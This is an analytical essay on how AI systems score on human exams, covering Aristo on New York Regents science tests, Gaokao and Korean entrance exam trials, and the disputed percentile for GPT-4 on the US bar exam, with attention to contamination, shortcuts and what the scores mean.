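The Allen Institute started Project Aristo in 2014 with a system that scored well below 50% even on fourth-grade multiple-choice questions. By early 2016, Clark and Etzioni reported averages of 75% for fourth grade, 63% for eighth grade and 41% for twelfth grade on Regents questions that Aristo had not seen. Most questions had four options, so guessing would give about 25%. On a broader set of fourth-grade questions from several states, Aristo scored 65%, ten points lower than on the Regents exam. Repetition in the Regents exams could explain part of the gap, but the other states' questions may have been harder.

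The institute also ran a public competition on eighth-grade questions. More than 700 teams entered, and scores rose from 32.5% in October 2015 to 58.8% by the end of January. Clark and Etzioni took this as proof that an exam can focus researchers' attention on a problem, but they wrote that no system came close to passing a complete fourth-grade exam.

Three years later, Clark and colleagues reported that Aristo got 91.6% on the eighth-grade questions and more than 83% on the twelfth-grade ones. By then it had eight components, called solvers, each designed to answer either every question or a particular type. One was essentially a search engine. It combined the question with each option, looked for the best-matching sentence in a large body of text, and chose the option with the highest match. Another measured how strongly the words in the question were associated with those in each option.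 Others combined short facts or reasoned about how an increase in one quantity affects another.

Most of the improvement came from two solvers built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers trained them further, first on general reading comprehension and then on science questions, and gave them relevant sentences from the search along with each question.

General-purpose models trained on large amounts of text were mainly responsible for the success on the part of the exam without diagrams, which neither side of the dispute had quite expected. Davis had written that passing would almost certainly require major advances in representing knowledge, reasoning and interpreting diagrams. Clark and Etzioni had also expected the exam to force progress in modeling the world, although they added that it would be a startling result if existing data-driven methods were enough.

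### What the 91.6% covered

The letter A comes from the title of the Aristo paper. New York grades this exam by four performance levels rather than letters, and a final score of 85 or more earns the highest, "Meeting the Standards with Distinction". Clark and colleagues compared Aristo's percentage with that threshold but called the comparison loose, because Aristo answered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. The table gives their estimates of how common each type of question is.

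| Type of question | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, no diagram | 45% | 25% | 40% |
| Multiple choice with a diagram | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Written answer, no diagram | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Written answer with a diagram | 25% | 45% | 20% |

Aristo's eighth-grade score covers about a quarter of the questions. The researchers left out questions with diagrams because they were interested in language and reasoning. They left out questions with written answers because these often require explanation and because few remain once those with diagrams are removed (38 out of 482 over thirteen years of eighth-grade exams).

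A program that reads only text could have answered some of the excluded questions. On the 2014 fourth-grade exam, 22 of the 45 questions include a diagram, photograph, graph or table, but several don't depend on it. One shows a toaster and asks what kind of energy it produces from electricity to toast bread. Excluding every question with a picture is a simple rule that nobody can apply selectively to favor a program, but it removes easy questions as well as hard ones.

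Students' results also include a laboratory test. According to *Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test*, an information sheet on the website of the teachers' union NYSUT, students spend fifteen minutes at each of three stations. They classify plastic creatures and a real specimen under a microscope, roll a golf ball down a ramp and make predictions from the data, and measure blocks of wood to work out how density affects what the blocks do in water.

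The laboratory test counts for about 15% of the final score, not the roughly 40% that Clark and colleagues give. The conversion chart in the New York State Education Department's *New York State Grade 8 Intermediate-Level Science Test* (2019) gives a final score of 85 to a pupil with full written marks and no laboratory marks, and 15 to one with full laboratory marks and no written marks. The union's sheet also gives the laboratory this share. Clark and colleagues may have based their figure on the raw marks, which in 2019 were 85 for the written test and 50 for the laboratory test, a ratio of about 63 to 37.

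The same chart can be used to estimate Aristo's score on the whole exam. If a quarter of the 85 written marks were for multiple-choice questions without diagrams, a candidate who earned 91.6% of those marks and no others would have 19 or 20 raw marks, which convert to 24 or 25 out of 100. That is in the lowest of the four levels, which ends at 43. Even perfect answers to all the multiple-choice questions, including those with diagrams, would bring only about 47 points, and the state expects 65. The estimate of 24 or 25 is a minimum, because nobody tried Aristo on the other questions and it would have gotten some right. Still, the researchers had measured much less than "an A on the exam" implies.

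Aristo's test set was also small, with 119 eighth-grade questions. Its score of 91.6% means 109 correct answers, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 85% to 95%.

### Checking for shortcuts

Clark and colleagues ran several checks to see whether Aristo relied on shortcuts. They first tested it on the exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project began and were not in its datasets. Aristo averaged 92.8% on the three fourth-grade exams and 93.3% on the three eighth-grade ones. These scores make it unlikely that years of adjustments had just fitted the system to one set of questions.

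The result does not answer Davis's worry about repetition. The researchers kept each Regents exam entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, but similar questions from different years could still be split between the two. A system trained on the question about two plants could be tested on the similar one about two bean seeds. The result also doesn't rule out contamination of the language models, since the state puts old papers and answer keys online; the New York State Education Department's *Grade 4 Elementary-Level Science Test* archive goes back to 2004. The result supports the reliability of the score, but has little bearing on whether the questions require everyday knowledge.

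In some multiple-choice datasets, the wrong answers have a recognizable style, so a program can pick the right one without seeing the question. Clark and colleagues also checked for this, by training a version of their RoBERTa solver on the answer options alone. It scored 38%, well below its score with the questions but above the 25% expected from guessing. If the options gave the answer away completely on some questions and the solver guessed on the rest, those questions would make up about 17% of the total. So patterns in the options can explain only a small part of Aristo's score. This supports Clark and Etzioni's earlier argument that the exams were hard to game, but it doesn't exclude shortcuts that also use the question, such as the association between "sunny" and "light".

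Next, the researchers increased the number of options from four to eight. They tried many wrong answers, kept those that fooled Aristo, and retrained the system on the new questions. Its scores fell by about 10% on average. If Aristo had depended mainly on eliminating implausible options, the drop should have been much larger, especially as the chance of a lucky guess was now one in eight. However, the retraining made the test easier, because Aristo could learn what the new wrong answers were like. Clark and colleagues concluded that the system did well but still had blind spots. The result somewhat supports Clark and Etzioni, though again it concerns whether the system matched answers to questions sensibly, not its knowledge of the world.

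The mistakes are more informative about everyday knowledge. Clark and colleagues examined 30 of the 248 questions that Aristo got wrong in its development set, a separate collection used to check progress. In 17 cases, the search had found no sentence that supported the right answer. One of these questions asked for a difference between an eagle and a pelican, and Aristo chose how they reproduce instead of how they catch food. No sentence in its library compared the two birds. Another question asked which object was most likely to float. Aristo chose a hard rubber ball over a table tennis ball because it had found a sentence about a rubber ball that might float.

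Eight more mistakes were on questions that required reading a situation closely. In one, a student grows fungus samples with equal agar and light but different amounts of garlic. Asked for the independent variable, Aristo answered the amount of growth. The question has the same structure as the one about the two plants, which Clark and Etzioni thought required a model of experimentation. Aristo evidently did not have a dependable model of this kind.

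These failures are evidence for both sides. As Clark and Etzioni said, the exams contain questions on which a system loses marks if it lacks ordinary knowledge. But Aristo scored above 90% despite such gaps, so either there were few of these questions or it could answer enough of them without that knowledge.

### The probes

Clark and colleagues also wanted to know whether Aristo had picked up general skills from its training. They gave it five sets of questions unlike the exams, without training it on them first.

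| Skill | What Aristo had to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Find the person who is *not* tall | 94% |
| Conjunction | Find the person with two to five properties at once | 98% falling to 80% |
| Polarity | Answer a question, then change the answer when a word such as "negative" becomes "positive" | 67.1% |
| Factuality | Decide whether an event happened, for example if someone regretted it | 66.5% |
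| Counting | Say how many objects someone is holding after picking up and dropping things | 6% |

The negation result makes it hard to argue that Aristo ignored small words and matched only topics. The researchers had informally noticed that Aristo almost always changed its answer correctly when they added "not" to a question. But the formal test was narrow. In their example, three people are tall and one is short, so a system that always picked the odd one out would also be right. The polarity score is more impressive than it looks, because Aristo got credit only if it answered both versions of a question correctly, and guessing would achieve that only a quarter of the time.

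In one exam question, Aristo correctly answered that city administrators could save energy by lowering bus and subway fares. When the researchers changed the options so that one raised fares and another raised the cost of gasoline, Aristo chose the gasoline option. A program that only looked for words about public transport would have still chosen fares. Clark and colleagues concluded that Aristo was doing some form of reasoning, though probably not the kind a person would use. This supports Clark and Etzioni's view that preparing for an exam can produce abilities that go beyond the exam.

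The results on counting questions support Davis. In a typical question, Daniel picks up a football, drops it and gets some milk, and the candidate has to say how many objects he is holding. A child who can pass eighth-grade science can certainly answer that, so no examiner would bother to ask. Aristo scored 6%, when guessing would have given 25%. The researchers explain that it often chose "three", which was seldom the right answer, so the score reflects this quirk as well as an inability to count. They also say that Aristo could do almost perfectly on these tests after training on them. The system could therefore learn the skill, but a high exam score did not show whether it had done so.

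The five probes tested whether Aristo relied on shortcuts and how it handled language. None included questions about watermelons, closed eyes or dead cows, so they left open how much obvious knowledge Aristo had. Clark and colleagues acknowledged that exams are an imperfect test of scientific understanding and accepted Davis's point that they don't directly test simple counting, reasoning about time or obviously impossible situations. They also acknowledged that a system can answer multiple-choice questions with weaker evidence than it would need to write an answer.

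### Later models

The Allen Institute had meanwhile collected the fourth- and eighth-grade Regents questions and thousands of others into a larger dataset, ARC. It has 7,787 questions for grades 3 to 9. Its harder part, ARC-Challenge, contains the 2,590 questions that both a search-based program and a word-association program got wrong. Clark and Etzioni could cite this as evidence that the simplest shortcuts fail on a third of the questions, but both programs could also fail on a question that doesn't require knowledge of everyday life.

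ARC-Challenge did not stay difficult for long. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered 96.3% of its questions correctly. Diagrams followed in 2024, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 94.2% on AI2D, the institute's collection of multiple-choice questions about school science diagrams. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones do well even on university physics diagrams. A researcher repeating the Aristo study today would have little reason to leave out questions with diagrams or written answers, which together make up three quarters of the eighth-grade questions, though the hands-on tasks with the golf ball and the microscope would still require a robot.

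## China's Gaokao and other university entrance exams: whether questions hard for students are hard for models

China's university entrance exam, the Gaokao, has a new secret paper every June, whereas New York's science exams repeat similar questions from year to year and the state puts the old papers online. The Gaokao is also one of the largest exams in the world, with 12.9 million people registered in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

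Universities use entrance exams to choose among candidates of widely varying ability, so the exams need easy questions to separate the weaker candidates and hard questions to separate the strongest. A student who scores 60% has usually answered most of the easy questions correctly and missed most of the hard ones, so you can tell roughly from the total what that student can and can't do. A model's total can be read the same way only if the questions that are hard for students are also hard for the model.

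### How a new paper limits contamination

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom check whether it contains test questions or close copies of them. A new exam is a simple defence, because a model released before the exam cannot have trained on the exam paper.

In *GAOKAO-Eval*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to the June 2024 Gaokao. They set a cutoff of 6 June, collected the question papers as soon as the exam ended, and tested only models that were already out.

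The rule works best for models that anyone can download, because the downloaded file stays the same. Lei and colleagues describe their models as open-source, but one of them, GPT-4o, runs on OpenAI's servers, where the company can change it. An assistant with web access can also look up published answers, no matter how old its training data is.

Timing also doesn't prevent a new question from resembling an old one. The researchers had trained one of the models, their own WQX, on 17.5 million exam questions from websites and books. Students also practise on old papers, so this is hardly cheating, but WQX's score partly reflects extensive exam practice. The exam's style may make such practice less useful. A student told Xinhua that Gaokao questions are designed to defeat routine methods and attempts to guess what will come up, and China's education ministry warned families in 2026 about advertisements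 claiming that AI could predict the questions.

### What GAOKAO-Eval found

Fifty-four experienced Gaokao examiners marked the written answers without knowing that they came from AI. At least three teachers reviewed each question, and the researchers averaged their marks. The table shows four models' results on one version of the exam, with science subjects.

| Model | Chinese (of 150) | Maths (of 150) | English (of 150) | Physics, chemistry and biology (of 300) | Total (of 750) |
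|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQX | 112 | 74 | 138.5 | 144 | 468.5 |
| GPT-4o | 111.5 | 73 | 141.5 | 141 | 467 |
| Qwen2-72B, text only | 124 | 68 | 139 | 134 | 465 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.5 | 21 | 116.5 | 106 | 321 |

These models are all more than two years old. The best of them earned over 90% of the marks in English and just under half in maths.

Lei and colleagues found that the models scored about as well on the last question of each exam as on the first, although the last is much harder for students. Across all questions, difficulty and score were only weakly correlated, and questions of similar difficulty got very different scores. They also compared the scores with the Rasch model, in which the chance of success falls steadily as difficulty rises, and reported an R² of −0.23 (−0.22 elsewhere in the paper).

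R² measures how well a set of predictions fits the data:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and negative for worse ones. It can be negative because, despite its name, it is not the square of a number here. Suppose a model scores 70%, 50%, 80% and 60% on four questions, from easiest to hardest. The average is 65%, and predicting it every time gives squared errors of 25 + 225 + 225 + 25 = 500. A curve that predicts 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% gives 100 + 400 + 400 + 100 = 1,000, so R² is 1 − 1,000/500 = −1. A value of −0.23 means that the Rasch curve's squared errors were 23% larger than if Lei and colleagues had ignored difficulty and predicted the average every time.

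They concluded that high scores do not reflect "human-aligned capabilities", by which they mean abilities that decline with difficulty as a person's do.

### Whether the difficulty ratings support the conclusion

To show that different questions are hard for models than for students, a researcher has to know which ones students find hard. Lei and colleagues did not have candidates' results for each question, so they combined human annotators' ratings with Elo, the system that ranks chess players from the results of their games. They used pairwise comparisons in place of games, and language models made some of the judgments. The resulting ratings had a correlation of up to 0.94 with those of human experts, but they were themselves partly based on expert opinion.

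Experts' ratings are also an imperfect guide to how hard candidates will find a question. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such ratings agreed only moderately with difficulty measured from candidates' results. Language models' ratings are similarly imperfect. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026), ten models rated 1,031 questions from Brazil's entrance exam, the ENEM. Even the best ranked the questions by difficulty only moderately well, and the models consistently underestimated their difficulty. Newer models are not necessarily better. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-4.1's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with student results on four tests, while GPT-5's had 0.34.

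Errors in the difficulty ratings make any real relationship between difficulty and a model's scores look weaker. If the true correlation were −0.6 and the ratings correlated at 0.5 with true difficulty, the researchers would see a correlation of only about −0.3, assuming the rating errors were unrelated to the model's performance.

In the Rasch formula, one unit of difficulty always has the same effect on the odds of success. Difficulty estimates from candidates' answers are automatically in these units, but judges' ratings have to be converted, and if the converted scale is too wide, the curve falls too steeply and fits badly. A curve with an adjustable slope would flatten out and predict about as well as the average, so a negative R² for the Rasch fit suggests that the slope was wrong for these data, but it doesn't show whether the models or the scale were responsible.

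An R² near 1 was always unlikely, because a single model scores either zero or full marks on a multiple-choice question with one right answer, and no smooth curve can predict such scores closely. A student who followed the Rasch formula exactly would have a 73% chance of correctly answering a question one unit below her ability and a 27% chance on a question one unit above it. On a test split evenly between the two, even these true probabilities would give an R² of only about 0.21 for her individual answers. For the same reason, very different scores on equally difficult questions are not surprising in themselves.

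GAOKAO-Eval compares the models with a theory of how people answer rather than with the marks of real students. Researchers could fit the same curve, with the same difficulty ratings, to students' marks. If it fitted those well and the models' marks badly, the conclusion would be much stronger.

Lei and colleagues also measured difficulty by the number of tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI's o1 model used to reason about each question. With this measure, R² rose to 0.10, which still leaves about 90% of the variation in scores unexplained.

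They also reported that examiners often disagreed about the models' answers, especially in politics and history. They counted a mark as inconsistent if it was more than one standard deviation from the average for that model and subject. In a normal distribution, about 32% of values are that far from the average, however closely the examiners agree. The highest rate they mention, 41% in politics, is therefore little help in judging how large the disagreements were. The formula also doesn't compare the models' answers with students' answers.

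Some individual mistakes are better evidence for their view. One model invented a classical Chinese poem, another copied out a whole passage when asked for a brief summary, and a third reached the right answer through faulty steps. A student who reached the right answer through faulty steps on a multiple-choice question would also get full marks.

### Comparisons with real candidates

Säuberli and colleagues had data that GAOKAO-Eval lacked on what share of test-takers chose each option for each question. They used 549 questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American schoolchildren, and 504 Cambridge reading questions for learners of English. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the correct letter, averaged over four orderings of the options.

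The match between models and people was best on Cambridge's intermediate reading questions. Most of the other statistically significant correlations came from the American reading questions and eighth-grade history, and they varied by grade. Economics showed little relationship. The negative correlations on fourth-grade history came from a second analysis, which used the difficulty values the test's makers calculated.

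In that second analysis, Säuberli and colleagues ran the control by comparing the predictions for an average student with students' real results, and those correlations were close to 1. Bad difficulty ratings therefore can't explain the low correlations for models. The models also resembled one another far more than they resembled people, and they were poor at predicting which wrong answers students would choose.

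However, these were small to medium-sized open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and they had to answer with a single letter. A model's confidence in that letter may be a poor guide to which questions it would get wrong after working through them.

Brazil publishes the anonymized answers of millions of ENEM candidates every year, so the exam has unusually good data on people. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with the 2022 candidates. GPT-4 got 93% of the questions right in humanities, 84% in languages, 71% in natural sciences and 23% in maths, where guessing among the five options would get 20%. Brazilian students also do worse in natural sciences and maths than in the other two subjects. However, the study's figures show that students at every socioeconomic level did slightly worse in natural sciences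 than in maths, whereas GPT-4 scored three times as high in natural sciences. Locatelli and colleagues suspected that the number of reasoning steps a question required affected the models' results more than its difficulty for people. Their set-up probably strengthened this effect, because GPT-4 had to answer with a letter without any working.

Models that can work through a problem do far better. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto scored ten models using the official difficulty, discrimination and guessing values for the 2022 and 2023 ENEM questions. OpenAI's o3 got 94% right overall and 84% in maths. Taschetto and Fileto found that maths was the hardest of the four areas for both people and models, and that human sciences was easier for both. But this compares only four areas, so people and models could easily still differ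 widely in which individual questions are hard for them.

Their method also shows what an overall score can conceal. The models o1 and o3-mini had almost the same overall ability, 2.25 and 2.24 on a scale where one unit is about one standard deviation among candidates. Yet o1 got 96% of the language questions and 80% of the maths questions right, while o3-mini got 87% and 84%. (Putting a model on this scale assumes that values calculated from people's answers also hold for machines, which is a question of measurement invariance.)

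Other studies find some overlap between what is hard for people and what is hard for models, but the amount varies. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), difficulty calculated from models' answers had a weak positive correlation with human-based measures on ARC, the collection of school science questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark, the correlation was mostly absent or negative. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) found no clear drop in accuracy on harder questions from the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants, but its difficulty labels were coarse, such as "medium" and "hard", or the number of blanks to fill in.

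By contrast, Zhou and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which the order of question difficulty based on GPT-3.5's answers closely matched the human order, with a correlation of 0.83. How well the two match evidently depends a great deal on the test and on how the model is used.

Sometimes the differences have an obvious cause. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on Japanese quiz questions. Relative to people, the models had more trouble when the answer was a number or had no Wikipedia entry. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts had failed, and the researchers who looked through these could not find a single explanation.

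Comparing models with people on hard questions needs some care because people score so low on them. *An Improved Traditional Chinese Evaluation Suite for Foundation Model* (2024) reports that Qwen-72B beat people on hard questions but did worse on average, since most of the questions were easy. This looks like the flat pattern in GAOKAO-Eval, now with real human results. But a question counted as hard only if no more than 25% of people got it right, and random guessing on four-option questions would, on average, do at least as well as those people did.

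A very strong model can score almost as well on hard questions as on easy ones even if it follows the Rasch formula perfectly. Under that formula, a candidate whose ability is 5 has a 99.9% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −2 and a 95% chance on one of difficulty 2. Similar accuracy on easy and hard questions is therefore surprising in a model that scores about 60%, like the best ones in GAOKAO-Eval, but not in one that scores 98%.

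A model may also have learned which questions are hard for students, even if they aren't hard for the model. Zhou and colleagues used 15 fraction problems that 536 American schoolchildren had answered. When they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to answer as a typical student would, the problems' difficulty for the model had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with their difficulty for the children. When they also told it which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each imaginary student had mastered, the correlation rose to between 0.86 and 0.90. This was the best of their eight cases, on one narrow subject.

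### What a machine gets to read

How hard a question is for a machine also depends on how much work people do on it beforehand. The clearest early case is Japan's Todai Robot project, which the National Institute of Informatics began in 2011. According to NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), the project first aimed for a high score on the national entrance test by 2016, and then for admission to the University of Tokyo, or Todai.

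The organizers labeled the structure of the exam papers and the type of each question for the programs. Students have to work out for themselves which passage a question refers to and what kind of answer it requires. Giving a program this information makes the exam easier, even if every word of the original is kept, and the program's score then partly reflects the annotators' reading of the paper.

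The team also supplied knowledge that the examiners had taken for granted. World history was the robot's strongest subject, with 76 marks on a mock test, 30 above the average. Noriko Arai, who led the project, told the Government of Japan (2016) that one key reason was that the team had given the robot several thousand examples of common sense, such as that people cannot make things happen after they die and that people, not objects, spread religions. These are similar to the facts that Davis said exams leave out. If Arai was right, some history questions do depend on such facts, but the team would have had to run the test again without the examples to learn how many marks they added.

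In November 2016 the team gave up on getting the robot into the University of Tokyo. Arai told The Japan Times (2016) that AI was not good at questions that required a broad grasp of meaning. By then the robot had a deviation score above 57, on a Japanese scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. *The Limits of AI* reports that this put it in the top 20% of final-year students and that Arai's aim had always been to find out what AI could not do. AI soon improved in English, however. Univ Journal reported that a later deep-learning system from the institute and the telecoms company NTT scored 185 out of 200 on the 2019 English paper, a deviation score of 64.1.

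Later studies also prepared their questions, mainly by dealing with the images. Locatelli and colleagues used a version of the ENEM exam for candidates with impaired vision, which includes detailed descriptions of the images. These descriptions may point out a feature of a graph that other candidates have to notice for themselves. Their advantage is that the examiners wrote them for people, without any particular program in mind.

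GAOKAO-Eval left the images out of Chinese, maths and English, and tried two ways of handling them in other subjects. When Qwen's small vision model answered the questions with images, it scored 4 in geography, 6 in chemistry and 19 in physics. When the much larger text model answered without seeing any images, it scored 70, 44 and 42. The difference in size accounts for some of the gap. But the text model scored 70 out of 100 in geography without seeing any maps, so that mark isn't evidence that it can read them.

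### The exams of 2026

Current models score far higher on the Gaokao. Yangcheng Evening News' *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026) reports a trial of eight models on that year's papers, with two experienced teachers marking the written answers blind. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 shared the highest total that included physics, 708, presumably out of the usual 750. GPT-4o scored 241 marks fewer in 2024, though on a different paper with different markers. The trial also had weaker safeguards against contamination and wording errors than GAOKAO-Eval, because it used the web versions of the models and questions that the newspaper pieced together from several copies circulating online.

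In its maths results, the models did about equally well on easy and medium questions, and most of the differences between them came from the hardest problems at the end. So by 2026 the models were losing maths marks mainly where students do, unlike the flat pattern of 2024. But some of those marks were lost for reasons that had little to do with whether the mathematics was right. Spark X2, for example, lost 2 of the 17 marks on a final problem for using a symbol from university mathematics.

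In the same article, the mathematics educator Wu Kang predicted that in about a year AI would get full marks on an ordinary Gaokao maths paper. A week earlier, the technology site Zhidongxi had already reported that Tencent's assistant Yuanbao scored 150 out of 150 (*从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？*, 2026).

South Korea's entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test, produced a similar result in November. In *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) gave three AI systems the 28 English reading questions and 46 maths questions, including those from all three electives, and checked their answers against the official key.

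| System | English reading (of 28) | Maths (of 46) | Questions without a definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, paid, high effort | 28 | 46 | 0 |
| Perplexity, free | 27 | 44 | 2 |
| ChatGPT, free | 28 | 32 | 12 |

Jung states that this was not a controlled ranking. The settings and the use of tools differed, and the times were approximate. For example, Claude used Python, according to its output, to check its answers to two probability questions, which no student could do. The exam was so new that it was very unlikely to be in the training data, but the official answers were already public, so a stricter trial would also have blocked web access.

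The systems' few failures have no obvious connection to how hard the questions were for students. Perplexity left two questions blank, one with a chart and one with the graph of a function, because it could not reliably recover the images from the PDF files. When Claude read the same kind of file, the formulas came through as garbled text, so it converted the pages to images and read those. In the Todai Robot project, people had done that sort of preparation.

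Claude answered all 74 questions correctly, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 95% to 100%. Because Claude made no mistakes to compare with those of Korean students, a researcher testing whether the same questions are hard for both would need a harder exam or another sign of difficulty, such as how much reasoning Claude used on each question.

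## The US bar exam: what a percentile means

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the US bar exam, and news outlets and legal scholars widely repeated the figure. A percentile suits university entrance exams, which are meant to rank people, but the bar exam certifies law graduates for a licence to practise.

The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes and many states use. According to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, it is meant to test what every lawyer should know and be able to do before getting a licence. It takes 12 hours over two days.

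| Part | Tasks | Time | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 50% |
| Multistate Essay Exam | 6 essay questions | 3 hours | 30% |
| Multistate Performance Test | 2 practical tasks, such as writing a memo from supplied documents | 3 hours | 20% |

The total score is out of 400, and each state sets its own pass mark. The Texas Board of Law Examiners' *Scoring and Weighting the Texas Bar Exam (UBE)* gives the Texas pass mark as 270, which is also the most common among the states. A strong result on one part can make up for a weak one on another.

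### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 298 on the bar exam and ranked in the top 10% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th percentile. Outside researchers working with the legal technology company Casetext ran the exam. Their own paper, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), gives a total of 297, with 157 points for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the performance tasks. GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with an average of 68% for students on NCBE's practice platform.

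The percentile is harder to trace because NCBE does not publish percentiles for the UBE and OpenAI cited no source for this one. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a passing remark in an early draft of the Katz paper that a chart from "a recent exam administration" put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile. The best match he could find was a February 2019 chart from Illinois, which at the time ran its own similar exam.

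Most people first take the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. February scores remain lower than July scores. The national average on the multiple-choice part was 131.2 in February 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Multistate Bar Examination mean score inches up for February exam* (2026), and 140.7 in July, according to TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026).

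### One score, several percentiles

Martínez kept GPT-4's score of 298 but changed the norm group, the test-takers it is ranked against. He first used the Illinois chart for July, which put the score at about the 68th percentile. Nearly a quarter of July candidates nationally are repeating the exam, so he then estimated how first-time candidates alone would score.

NCBE had published their average on the multiple-choice part, 143.8. The written parts are scaled to have about the same average, so he took the average total to be 287.6. He worked out the spread of the totals from New York's pass rate, with the formula

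σ = (x − μ) / z

Here σ is the standard deviation, x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is how many standard deviations the pass mark is from the average, given the share of candidates who failed. His percentiles imply a σ of about 35 points. A score of 298 is therefore 0.3 standard deviations above the average, which is higher than about 62% of people in a normal distribution. Finally, he removed everyone who scored below 270 to compare GPT-4 with people who had passed.

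| Norm group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written parts (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(His abstract says 48th for the whole exam among those who passed, but his results say 45th, and so does the arithmetic.)

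Out of 1,000 first-time candidates, about 620 would score below GPT-4's 298, which puts it at the 62nd percentile. About 310 of those would score below 270 and fail. Among the 690 who pass, 620 − 310 = 310 would score below GPT-4, which puts it at the 45th percentile. GPT-4's answers are the same in both cases, but the second calculation leaves out the candidates who failed, who are half of those it outscored.

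GPT-4's written percentile falls so far because its score of 140 is only five points above the cutoff Martínez used for that half of the exam. Removing everyone below 135 leaves few people who scored lower than GPT-4. Martínez conceded that this cutoff was unrealistic, since a candidate with weak essays can still pass by doing well on the multiple-choice part, so the 15th percentile is probably a little too low. If scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.7, the same assumptions would put GPT-4's written work at about the 20th percentile of those who passed.

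The score also depends on the prompt. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part 50 times with prompts like the original ones and got almost exactly the same accuracy, 75.6%. When he only asked the model to answer the question, it got 70.9%, and when he added worked examples and detailed instructions, it got 79.5%. Among people who passed, those two scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

### Why a percentile is the wrong scale

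A score of 270 is at the 58th percentile of February candidates, the 37th of July candidates and the 31st of first-time candidates, and at the bottom of those who passed. In a state with a pass mark of 270, a candidate with that score gets the same licence as one who scores 350. Martínez similarly qualifies his own percentiles, noting that candidates have little professional reason to score above the pass mark, so a high percentile means less here than on a law school admission exam, where higher scores help.

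The same score can also have a different percentile from year to year, even if the exam's standard stays the same. The average July multiple-choice score fell from 142.4 in 2025 to 140.7 in 2026. If the standard deviation stayed at about 17.5 points, as Martínez's estimates imply, a score of 158 would have risen from the 81st percentile to the 84th just because other candidates did worse.

The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, and their main claim, that GPT-4 could pass, had never depended on a percentile. Katz and colleagues list pass marks from 260 to 273, and a 2018 list in The Bar Examiner goes up to 280. GPT-4's score of 297 is above all of them, whichever norm group is used. Martínez accepts that this would change only if the essay marks were wildly wrong.

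His comparison with people who passed puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile. That is close to the middle of the group, so GPT-4 did about as well on this exam as a typical new lawyer.

### Marking a model's essays

States train their essay markers, give them a detailed guide for each question, and check that they apply the same standards. Markers first practice on 30 essays without knowing who wrote them. In the study by Katz and colleagues, two of the coauthors, a law professor and a practicing attorney, agreed on marks for GPT-4's answers by comparing them with "good" answers that state bars had published. They knew which answers came from GPT-4. Martínez points out that nobody knows what marks the good answers had received, so they are a poor guide to what GPT-4 should get. As a check, Katz and colleagues showed samples of GPT-4's answers to other lawyers, who judged them at least as favorably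 as the two coauthors had.

The researchers also made the essay questions somewhat easier for the model. They gave it one part of each question at a time, because it then wrote more detailed answers, and reworded the parts as full sentences. A student gets the whole question at once and has to divide the time among the parts.

GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on each written part, and Katz and colleagues appear to have converted this to points by simply giving it 70% of those available, 84 out of 120 and 56 out of 80. On the real exam, NCBE scales the written marks to the multiple-choice scores, so the value of a 4.2 depends on how well everyone else wrote. GPT-4's scaled total for the two parts could be higher or lower than 140. The written percentiles in the table therefore compare an unscaled mark for GPT-4 with scaled marks for people.

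GPT-4 would have scored below 270 only if its written work had earned fewer than 113 points, an average of about 3.4 out of 6 instead of 4.2. For that to be the correct score, two experienced lawyers must have marked the average answer 0.8 too high, which is possible but unlikely. A much smaller error would change the percentile substantially. Martínez calculates that nine fewer points, about a quarter of a mark per answer, would drop the written work from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th.

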